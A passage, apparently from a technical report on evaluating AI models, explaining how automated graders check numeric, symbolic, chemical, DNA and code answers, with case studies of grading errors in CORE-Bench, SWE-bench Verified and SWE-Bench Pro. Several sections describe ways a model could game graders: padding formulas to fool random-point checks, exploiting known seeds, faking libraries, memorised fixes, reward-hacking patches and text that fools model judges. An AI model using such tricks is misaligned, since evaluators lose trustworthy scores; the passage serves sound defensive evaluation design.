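A relative tolerance that looks strict can accept wrong whole numbers. If an answer is one more than the key g, the grader accepts it when 1 ≤ r·g, which means g ≥ 1/r. With r = 0.0001, the threshold is 10,000. An answer of 10,001 passes for a key of 10,000, where the allowed difference is exactly 1, but 9,001 fails for a key of 9,000, where the allowed difference is 0.9. Xin found this exact jump from failing to passing in one of the audited graders. Larger keys let in more wrong answers, and for a key of 1,000,000 the grader accepts 100 wrong whole numbers on each side.

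A close answer is still wrong when the number counts or identifies something, such as the number of solutions to an equation, a port on a computer, or a year. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes 5% as the standard tolerance for questions about charts. This is sensible for the height of a bar, but it would accept 1915 when the correct answer is 2015.

Exact comparison of whole numbers works well once the code has extracted the final answer from a response. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on South Korea's university entrance exam, rules extracted a final answer from 74.1% of 95,072 responses to questions with whole-number keys. On those responses, exact matching and a model judge agreed 99.31% of the time.

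The grader should compare exact whole numbers as integers. Python's closeness function first converts its inputs to floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. It would treat 9,007,199,254,740,993 and 9,007,199,254,740,992 as identical even with a tolerance of zero. But some whole numbers are measurements. A city's population of 8,100,000, for example, is an estimate and needs a tolerance, so the answer key has to record whether each number is exact or measured.

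### How CORE-Bench marked correct answers wrong

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model is. It passes a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly. The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the 45 test-set tasks at the hardest level.

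Some research code gives slightly different results each time. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root represents the variation of the new run, and 1/n represents the uncertainty in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. For three runs, t is 4.303, so the half-width is

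4.303 × s × √(4/3) ≈ 4.97s

If the three runs give 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, then s = 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. The range is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the true spread. If all three runs give 0.81, then s and the half-width are both 0, and the grader rejects any other answer, even 0.8100000000000001. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so the interval gave the other numerical questions no tolerance.

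In late 2025 the CORE-Bench team tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the team's own software for letting a model run commands, and the model scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then supplied a setup based on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and the same model scored 78%. Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the team checked the answers by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one whose dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. Some of the eight grading errors came from tiny floating-point differences and others from questions with more than one valid reading.

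The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a score of 77.78% (35 of 45 tasks) before the corrections and 95.5% (42 of 44) after them. The net gain is seven passes, so one of the eight regradings apparently left the total unchanged. Only two of the model's ten original failures were real.

Kapoor observes that many such errors surface only once agents are strong. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and the team did not foresee that later agents would reach correct answers by slightly different methods. Stronger agents also lose more points at the same error rate, because a grader can wrongly reject only correct answers. Suppose it rejects one correct answer in six, roughly the rate for Opus 4.5. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks loses about 3 points, and only 4% of its recorded failures are grading errors. An agent that solves 95% loses about 16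 points, and 76% of its recorded failures are grading errors.

The team later used language models and manual reading to search the agents' logs for further problems. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 tasks, including seven with grading errors, four that nobody could solve and one whose key was wrong. Twenty tasks, including four of those 15, had flaws that helped agents by letting them find the answer without reproducing the paper. In one task, three manual runs had agreed, but after several agents "failed" it, the team ran the code twice more and got a different answer. In another, the answer depended on the version of Python, which repeated runs on one machine cannot reveal.

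The revised grader extends each interval by NumPy's default tolerances and accepts an unrounded answer where the key is rounded. This fixes the zero-width intervals, but NumPy's warning about small numbers still applies. If a key were a p-value of 0.000000001, an answer of 0 would pass. On the revised set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%. In December 2025, the UK government's version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, adopted a simpler method, which rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the key. A grader that does this should store keys as text, because a key of 0.90 stored as a number becomes 0.9, and the grader will then accept 0.94.

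All these corrections depended on reading the agents' answers. If the enclave had released only the total, Opus 4.5's score would have stayed at 78%.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to cover the differences between correct answers and narrow enough that guesses rarely succeed. How much correct answers differ depends on the task. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which asks for figures from the US Treasury's published bulletins, allows no error by default and rejects 543.1 million when the key is 543 million. That is reasonable if the exact figure can be worked out from the bulletins. An answer that depends on a physical measurement needs a wider tolerance.

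Suppose a question asks for the pressure drop across an air filter. The answer key is 250 pascals, measured with a standard error of 1.5%. Correct calculations also vary by about 1%, because handbooks give slightly different constants. Independent errors combine as √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8%, and two standard deviations are 3.6%, so a tolerance of 4% should cover nearly all correct answers.

The chance of a lucky guess depends on what the guesser already knows. If guesses spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between L and H, the chance of landing within a relative tolerance r of the key is

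ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) / ln(H / L)

provided the accepted range lies between L and H. The table compares a guesser who knows only that the answer is between 10 and 1,000 pascals with one who knows it to within a factor of two. The rejection rates assume that errors follow a normal distribution.

| Tolerance | Accepted range | Correct answers rejected | Guess from 10 to 1,000 succeeds | Guess from 125 to 500 succeeds |
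|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 245 to 255 | 27% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 240 to 260 | 3% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 225 to 275 | Under 0.1% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 125 to 375 | Under 0.1% | 23.9% | 79.2% |

A 4% tolerance is a good choice here. Tightening it to 2% would reject about a quarter of correct answers and add little protection against guessing. At 50%, even the less informed guesser is right about as often as on a four-option multiple-choice question.

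An answer containing a common mistake can also fall within the tolerance. If forgetting a correction for humidity changes the result by 3%, a 4% tolerance accepts answers with or without the correction. The designer should change the inputs so that the mistake produces an error larger than the tolerance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes models that stopped after one step of a calculation they should have repeated until the answer settled. In some problems, the first step already comes close to the final answer, so a tolerance can miss this mistake too.

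The tolerance affects scores more in some tests than in others. In *WirelessBench*, replacing exact matching with tolerances added 16.18 points for models answering directly and 5.59 points for agents that checked their work with tools. Ran and colleagues started from a 5% tolerance, and widening it to 20% added only 1.9 to 3.4 points for six models, so most of the answers their grader had rejected were far from the key. Faulty keys mattered more, since removing the 19 of 67 question templates they flagged as defective raised scores by 6 to 18 points. Small changes in tolerance can still alter rankings. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a model judge to grade twelve models on Indian financial rules, and one model fell from second place at zero tolerance to fourth at 0.1% and seventh at 1%.

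The parties to a sealed test can guard against a poorly chosen tolerance by having the enclave release the score at two or three tolerances fixed in advance. A large gap between the scores would show that many answers fell just outside the narrower tolerance, and the extra scores would reveal very little about the questions.

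## Recognising equal expressions, molecules and sequences

A tolerance works for numbers, but many answers are formulas, sets, molecules or DNA sequences. For these, the grader has to check whether the answer and the key describe the same object. It can't rely on how similar the text is, because one wrong sign makes a formula wrong, and two equal formulas may have hardly a character in common.

### Canonical and normal forms

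The most reliable method is to rewrite the answer and the key in a canonical form and compare the results character by character. A canonical form c gives every object exactly one spelling, so

a and b are equal if and only if c(a) = c(b).

A program can put a fraction in canonical form by cancelling the common factors and making the denominator positive, so 50/100 and −3/−6 both become 1/2. For a polynomial, it multiplies out the brackets, collects like terms and sorts them by power, so (x + 1)² and 1 + x(x + 2) both become x² + 2x + 1. If there are several variables, the program also needs a fixed order for them. Any order works, but the answer key and the answer have to go through the same program with the same settings.

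Algebra software often makes do with a normal form, which is weaker because it guarantees a unique spelling only for zero. That is enough to test equality, since a = b exactly when a − b = 0. Suppose a program puts everything over one denominator and multiplies out the numerator, but never cancels. It leaves (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 looking different, although they are equal. When it subtracts one from the other, it gets

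((x² − 1) − (x + 1)(x − 1)) / (x − 1) = 0 / (x − 1)

and can recognise zero from the numerator alone. Strictly, the two formulas differ at x = 1, where the first is undefined, but graders usually ignore this.

### How a symbolic check works

Many graders use SymPy, a free algebra library for Python. A typical check has five steps:

1. Parse the answer and the key, turning each string into a tree of operations.
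2. Subtract one from the other.
3. Simplify the difference, using rules such as sin²x + cos²x = 1.
4. Accept the answer if the result is zero.
5. Stop if the check exceeds a time limit.

Parsers can misread answers because ordinary notation is ambiguous. "1/2x" can mean half of x or 1 divided by 2x, and "e" can be a variable or the number 2.718. Some parsers also lose information. The grader written for the Qwen2.5 models can drop the exponent when it reads a boxed a². If it did this to both the answer key and the submitted answer, it would accept a³ when the correct answer is a².

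These faults can affect the answer key as easily as the model's answer. Math-Verify, which Hugging Face used to re-grade its leaderboard, looks for mathematics inside longer text and can misread a key that is a bare expression. Putting the key in a box, as models do with their answers, avoids the problem. Evaluators should check each parsed key, because a misread key can make every model lose the point.

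Parsing is also a security risk. SymPy's standard function for reading text runs that text as Python code, so a model under test could submit a command instead of a formula. SymPy's documentation warns against using the function on untrusted input. A sealed grader needs a parser that accepts only numbers, the variables named in the question and a short list of functions.

Two formulas are equal if their difference simplifies to zero, but they may also be equal when it does not, because the program may lack the right rule. A grader that marks every such case wrong therefore produces false negatives. To reduce these errors, the grader can evaluate the difference at a few points. A value clearly different from zero at any of them proves that the formulas differ. Cases that remain undecided should count towards the loss of coverage, and the enclave should release their number.

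Even a short answer can stall the program. Multiplying out (x + 1)^1,000,000, for example, produces 1,000,001 terms. The program therefore needs a limit, which should count operations instead of seconds so that the verdict doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

### What no grader can decide

Better simplification rules cannot remove every undecided case. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

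The theorem means that any grader for the whole class must sometimes err or fail to reach a verdict. It doesn't imply that such cases are common in exam answers, which are usually short. A grader can still avoid ever accepting a wrong formula if it accepts only those it has proved equal to the correct answer.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers belong to a class where equality is decidable:

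- **Polynomials with rational coefficients.** The program multiplies them out and compares the terms.
- **Rational functions, meaning one polynomial divided by another.** The program tests a/b = c/d by checking that ad − bc is zero.
- **Numbers built from whole numbers with roots and arithmetic.** For example, √2 + √3 equals √(5 + 2√6), and an algorithm can prove it.

Equations and inequalities between polynomials over the real numbers are decidable too, although the general algorithms can be very slow.

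### Testing equality at random points

Multiplying out two formulas to check whether they are equal is exact but can take too long. Expanding (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)…(x₄₀ + 1), for example, gives about a trillion terms. A faster test is to put the same random numbers into both formulas and compare the values.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often this test can go wrong. Let P be the difference between the two polynomials, and let d be its total degree, the largest sum of powers in any one term. Choose each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set of numbers S. If P is not the zero polynomial, then

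probability that P = 0 at the chosen point ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d members of S can mislead the test. The proof for several variables extends that argument one variable at a time.

For d = 20 and |S| = 1,000,000, the chance of accepting a wrong formula is at most 20/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. With three independent points, it is at most (1/50,000)³, or 1 in 125 trillion. The test never rejects a correct formula, because equal polynomials agree at every point.

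These figures assume exact arithmetic. At x = 500,000, both x²⁰ and x²⁰ + 1 are about 10¹¹⁴ and round to the same floating-point number. Python's integers are exact, so the two values stay distinct.

The bound also depends on the degree d, which the model can influence. If S contains the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 1,000,000) is zero at every point the grader could choose. A model could add this polynomial to the key's formula, and the wrong answer would still pass. The grader should therefore reject any answer above an agreed degree.

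A grader that draws fresh random points on each run is not deterministic, so the parties have to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates the points. But if the developer knows the seed in advance, a model could pass without finding the right formula. Suppose a question asks for a formula that counts certain patterns of size n, and the grader will test n = 12, 47 and 80. A model that could count those three cases by brute force could submit a quadratic that fits them. To prevent this, each party can load a secret number into the enclave before the run, and the grader can derive the seed from both. Repeating the run with the same two numbers gives the same verdicts.

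Testing at random points is still useful for formulas with sines, logarithms or roots, but the lemma no longer applies, and the comparison usually needs a small tolerance for rounding. The points must also cover the whole range that the question allows. For example, √(x²) equals x only when x is zero or positive, so a grader that tries only positive numbers would treat the two as identical.

### Sets, intervals, matrices and equations

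Some answers contain several expressions, and the grader needs a rule for each kind of collection:

- **Sets:** the order doesn't matter, so "2, 3, 5" equals "5, 3, 2". The grader has to pair up equal elements, because sorting the text fails if one list contains 1/2 and the other 0.5.
- **Points and vectors:** the order matters, and the grader compares them position by position.
- **Intervals:** both endpoints must match, and so must whether each endpoint belongs to the interval. "k < −5" and (−∞, −5) describe the same range.
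- **Matrices:** the dimensions must match, then every entry.
- **Equations:** x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4 describe the same line. A grader can move everything to one side and check that one result is a non-zero constant times the other.

The rule for equations misses some pairs that have the same solution. For example, x = 1 is the only solution of both (x − 1)² = 0 and x − 1 = 0, but their left sides are not constant multiples of each other. The question should state whether the answer should be an equation or its solutions.

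The same text can represent more than one type of answer. For example, "(1, 2)" may be a point or the interval between 1 and 2. In *MARIO Eval*, Zhang, Li and Fan (2024) built a grader that first identifies the answer's type and then applies the comparison for that type. On three sets of hand-marked answers to school-level problems, it agreed with the human verdict on 97% to 99% of answers, compared with 86% to 95% for three older scripts. The grader had to guess the type from the text or use a language model to identify it. An evaluator who writes the questions can avoid this guesswork by recording the type beside each key.

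### When an equal expression is not an answer

An equality check can also accept unfinished answers, and a grader that can do more mathematics will accept more of them. One problem that Zhang and colleagues used asks for a complete factorization of 36 − 4x². The key is 4(3 − x)(3 + x), and a symbolic check rightly accepts −4(x − 3)(x + 3). It would also accept "36 − 4x²", which only repeats the question. Likewise, if a question asks for 17 × 23, a grader that evaluates its input will turn the answer "17 × 23" into 391 and award the point.

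STACK, an open-source system for marking university mathematics, lets the teacher choose a separate answer test for each question. Its test for algebraic equivalence accepts any expression equal to the teacher's answer. A stricter test allows terms to change places but does no other algebra, so it accepts b + a for a + b but rejects x + x for 2x. Another test requires the answer to be both equal to the teacher's and factored. STACK can also check whether renaming variables makes two expressions equal, which helps when a solution contains an arbitrary constant that one person calls k and another calls n.

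FrontierMath, a benchmark of largely unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, uses similar checks with secret answer keys. Whole-number answers must match exactly. For other exact numbers, the script uses SymPy to check that the difference between the submitted and correct answers simplifies to zero, and some problems have their own script. The problem writers also had to choose answers that a model would be very unlikely to guess. In the original setup, models returned their answers as saved Python objects, which avoids the ambiguity of written formulas. But these were pickle files, which can run hidden commands when a program opens them, so two parties who distrust each other should use plain text and a strict parser.

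For a sealed test, the answer contract should therefore list the operations an answer may contain. If a question asks for the value of an integral, the list should leave out the integral sign.

### How often symbolic graders err

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of three widely used graders. They collected answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to problems from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset, which includes physics and finance. They used GPT-4o to label which answers actually matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

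They reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate. The mathematics column in the table averages recall over the four datasets.

| Grader | Method | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | Mostly string matching | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | Parses formulas and compares them | 92% | 58% |
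| Math-Verify | Parses formulas and compares them | 93% | 47% |

The graders rarely accepted a wrong answer, with precision of at least 99% in mathematics and 98% in general science. But they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and roughly half or more in general science. One rejected answer gave n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and another gave 45° where the key had π/4. The graders also rejected a larger share of stronger models' correct answers, partly because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated.

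A grader with high precision on a strong model's answers can have much lower precision on a weak model's. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader has 93% recall and 99% precision. It then accepts about 0.75 of the 20 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 3.8%. If another model answers only 5 questions correctly and the grader's error rates stay the same, the grader accepts about 4.7 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 57%.

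In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They ran a smaller DeepSeek model four times on each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, which recognises some equivalent formulas. The verifier rejected 226,000 boxed answers, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those answers found one mistake.

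This figure is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The false-negative rate must be much lower. There were about a million responses, so if nearly all contained a boxed answer and the accepted ones were correct, Prime Verifier rejected about 10% of correct answers. That is close to the rate Huang and colleagues found for other graders.

Xu and colleagues sorted the wrongly rejected answers into seven categories. The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and then notation. The last column of the table lists a suggested remedy for each example.

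| Category | Key | Rejected answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd | Ask for a choice from a list |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 | Name the unit in the question |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Convert both to intervals |
| Equivalent expressions | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | Compare symbolically |
| Numbers | 600/7 | 85.71 | State whether the answer must be exact |
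| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs in another order | Compare as sets |
| Symbols | πk | nπ | Name the constant in the question |

Only three of these remedies need better code. The other four change the question, and both parties can check that change more easily. Some of the rejections are debatable. For example, 85.71 is wrong if the question asked for an exact value.

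Careful question design and regular repairs can greatly reduce errors. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics contests, uses a parser that converts typeset answers into SymPy expressions. Many contests have only about 30 problems, so a few parsing errors can change a ranking. The team built a viewing tool that flags suspiciously short responses, parser errors, and cases where the correct answer appears in the reasoning but the parser did not extract it. A model judge also grades every answer. When its grade differs from the parser's, someone reads the response and corrects the parser if necessary.

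*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on the same project, reports that by 2026 the parser and the judge disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers. This differs from an error rate because both can make the same mistake. The figure is low partly because the project chose questions with a single unambiguous answer, such as those from AIME, a contest whose answers are whole numbers.

People cannot review disagreements inside an enclave, but another of the project's safeguards would work there. If the parser can't read an answer because of its format, the project asks the model to rewrite the answer in the required form. A sealed grader could send the same fixed message to every model. It should limit the reply to a few dozen tokens so that the model cannot use it to attempt the problem again.

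The parties could also pass rejected answers to a small model judge inside the enclave. In the mathematics tests by Huang and colleagues, adding a judge called general-verifier to Math-Verify raised average recall from 93% to 99% and kept precision at about 99%. But when the researchers replaced answers with text such as a claim to know the correct answer, the judge accepted it 22% of the time. Another judge, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing its reasoning. It raised recall to 98% and accepted no more than 1.1% of the fake answers in any of six types of attack. xVerify-3B would be the safer of the two, although it is still a model judge.

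### Molecules and sequences

The poor results in general science come partly from applying mathematical rules to answers that follow other conventions. Chemistry and biology have their own canonical forms, which a program can compute exactly for ordinary molecules and sequences. Richardson's theorem does not prevent this, because each molecule or sequence has a finite number of parts.

Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out the atoms in a line of text and usually leaves out the hydrogen. Ethanol, a chain of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, is "CCO" when written from the carbon end and "OCC" when written from the oxygen end. A grader that requires an exact match would treat these as different molecules. Chemistry software can convert both to a canonical SMILES by ranking the atoms according to their surroundings and always writing them in the resulting order.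 Different programs rank atoms differently, so the grader should run the key and the answer through the same version of the same program.

InChI, an international standard identifier for chemical substances, avoids this problem by specifying one procedure for everyone. It describes ethanol as

InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3

The first part after the version number is the formula, the next lists which atoms are connected, and the last shows where the hydrogen atoms are. The formula alone would not be enough, because dimethyl ether, a gas used in spray cans, is also C2H6O. Its oxygen atom sits between the two carbons, so its connections are written "c1-3-2".

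The evaluator still has to decide which differences matter. Carvone has two mirror-image forms, one of which smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. SMILES and InChI can both record the difference, but a writer may leave it out. If the key is the spearmint form and the answer gives only the atoms and bonds of carvone, the contract has to specify whether that earns the point. Standard InChI also gives the same identifier to some structures that differ only in the position of a hydrogen atom that moves easily. This is convenient for questions about a physical sample, but it produces false positives for questions about the exact structure.

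DNA sequences have fewer conventions. A DNA molecule usually has two strands, in which A pairs with T and C pairs with G, and biologists read the strands in opposite directions. Replacing each letter of one strand with its partner and reversing the result gives the other strand. For AACGT, the partners are TTGCA, which reads ACGTT in reverse, so AACGT and ACGTT describe the same double-stranded molecule. A grader can compute both spellings and keep the one that comes first alphabetically, here AACGT.

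Some DNA forms a closed loop, such as the small plasmids many bacteria carry, and its sequence can be written starting from any base. A ring written as GATTC can also appear as ATTCG, TTCGA, TCGAT or CGATT. Reading the opposite strand gives GAATC and its four other rotations. The canonical form is the alphabetically first of all ten, AATCG. A ring of n bases has at most 2n spellings, so even a simple program can quickly compare plasmids of several thousand bases.

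Applying these rules to the wrong kind of molecule makes the grader accept wrong answers. If the question asks for a primer, a short single strand that starts the copying of DNA, the reverse complement is a different molecule and will usually bind in the wrong place. The answer key should record whether the molecule has one strand or two and whether it is linear or circular, so that the grader treats two sequences as equal only if they describe the same molecule. When many different sequences would be correct, as in a design task, the grader has to test the answer's properties instead of comparing canonical forms.

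## Running the answer against unit tests and property checks

Canonical forms work when every correct answer describes the same object. But two programmers who fix the same bug will usually write different code, and some puzzles have thousands of valid solutions. For such questions, the grader runs or measures the answer and checks that it meets the question's requirements.

### How tests grade a program

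A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a question asks for a function that removes repeated items from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. One test might supply [3, 1, 3] and expect [3, 1]. A faulty function that also sorts the list returns [1, 3] and fails. If the only test input were [1, 1, 2], the same function would return [1, 2] and pass. Tests can also reject correct code. If they call the function `dedupe` but the question never gave that name, a correct function with any other name fails.

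Many coding benchmarks use repairs to real software. SWE-bench takes resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It doesn't see the tests, which fall into two groups, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains:

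- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed.
- **Regression tests** pass before the fix and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else they cover.

The model gets the point only if every test in both groups passes.

A careful grading procedure comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a harder successor to SWE-bench:

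1. The agent works on the project in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and libraries, for up to 50 minutes.
2. The grader saves the agent's changes as a patch.
3. It applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container.
4. It restores any test files that the agent changed and adds the hidden tests.
5. It runs the tests and records a pass only if all of them succeed.

The original benchmark ran the tests in the container that the agent had just used, so changes outside the patch could affect the verdict. Some agents that could not download a library made a fake one, and their code passed the tests in that container but failed in a clean one.

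The tests need a time limit too, because a faulty program may never finish.

### Property checks

A property check tests whether an answer meets the stated requirements, and it works on any object that a program can measure. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 50 olympiad problems in combinatorics. Each problem has its own checking program and requires a concrete object, such as a colouring, a graph or a tiling, in a prescribed format.

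One olympiad problem shows how this works. The solver places rectangular tiles on a square grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. On a 25 × 25 grid, the minimum is 32. A checker for this version would confirm that the tiles lie inside the grid, that no two overlap, that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square, and that there are 32 tiles. Any arrangement that meets these conditions is correct, even one the problem setter never thought of.

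The three best models each produced a valid object in 75% of attempts. A model judge graded their written proofs separately and gave high marks to some that came with no valid object. Because the format is strict, a sound construction fails if the model describes it in words or uses the wrong notation.

Property checks also suit counterexamples. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems, which left 4,707 false statements. For example, if a prime number p divides a × b, then p divides a or b. Without the word "prime", the statement is false, as p = 6, a = 2, b = 3 shows. A checker for this statement only needs to confirm that 6 divides 2 × 3 and that 6 divides neither 2 nor 3. It would also accept p = 4, a = 2, b = 2.

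A language model wrote these checkers, and some use shortcuts that would not work for every possible answer. One of the researchers therefore judged 177 answers independently and agreed with the checkers on 173, or 97.7%. The researcher found that two of the 101 answers the checkers had accepted were invalid and two of the 76 they had rejected were valid. With a sample of this size, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 94% to 99%. The checks took a median of 0.13 seconds.

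A property check doesn't need a stored solution, but its list of requirements must be complete. If the task is to sort a list and the checker tests only whether the output is in order, an empty list passes. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. Zhang and colleagues required each checker to accept a reference solution, which catches rules that are too strict. A checker that accepts everything would also pass that test, so the designer also needs wrong answers that the checker should reject.

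### Correct patches that the tests reject

In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

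- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch without a function of that name failed before any test could run.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check behaviour that the description leaves out. One task came from a change that had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covered one fault and the tests covered all three, so models often fixed what they were asked to fix and still failed.
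- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither group. OpenAI gives no example, but Dan and colleagues describe a task in SWE-Bench Pro whose instructions contradicted its tests. The instructions specified that a function would receive one type of object, and the test passed it another.

These flaws come from the way such benchmarks are built. The original programmers wrote the tests to check one change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. They had no reason to allow for other solutions.

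### What a score above 84% would mean

The percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, for a total of 82, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. That leaves 418 tasks, or 83.6%. A model that scores 90% has passed 450 tasks, so at least 32 of them must be flawed. If nobody could pass a flawed task by skill alone, the model must have passed those in some other way.

A model could pass a flawed task by choosing, by chance, the name or behaviour that the tests expect, since many of these tasks are extremely difficult rather than impossible. It may also have memorised the original fix, which has been online for years. OpenAI found evidence of memorisation. All the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned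 that a later version of the software had introduced the option that the tests required.

Those 31 passes are worth 6.2 points. A score above 84% is a warning sign, but lower scores could also include points that did not come from the model's skill. That includes the best published score at the time, which was 80.9%.

The audit does not show that the other 84% of tasks are sound, and the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI examined only the tasks that were hard for o3, where tests that reject correct patches are most likely to turn up. The other 362 tasks are clearly possible to pass, but some may have tests that are too weak.

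OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. The best models had scored 80.3% on the benchmark, so by that estimate a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Some of these passes can be explained without memorization, because the broken tasks include ones whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

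Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. They added missing requirements to the instructions instead of loosening the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or solution, had to solve each revised task from the text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, and many earlier failures had come from flaws in the benchmark.

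In a sealed test with fresh questions, a model can't pass a flawed task from memory. If 16.4% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the parties would probably mistake the missing points for a lack of ability.

### Wrong patches that the tests accept

Tests can also be too weak, because they try only a limited number of inputs. The first well-known measurement of this problem came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had. HumanEval's own reference solutions also turned out to be wrong for 11% of the problems.

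Larger projects have the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed along with the fix. A patch can therefore break something else and still pass. In one task, a mathematics library crashed on certain valid points. An AI-written patch stopped the crash and passed, but the library no longer raised the error it should for points with complex coordinates.

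Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and re-graded patches that had passed. The new tests rejected about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, before this re-grading, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because the tests were tied to details of the reference patch.

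*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. For 11 of them (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that an AI model had written to pass without fixing the issue, and that behaved differently from the reference patch. An earlier version of the audit put the rate at about 28.5%, which Gupta and Joshi quote, but Rajan later found that three of the 14 tasks counted in that version had passed only with the correct fix.

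This rate describes what the tests would allow, and it depends on the model trying to get incorrect patches past them. A stronger model succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. Some of the accepted patches may also be legitimate alternatives. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue. The sample covers only two of the 12 projects.

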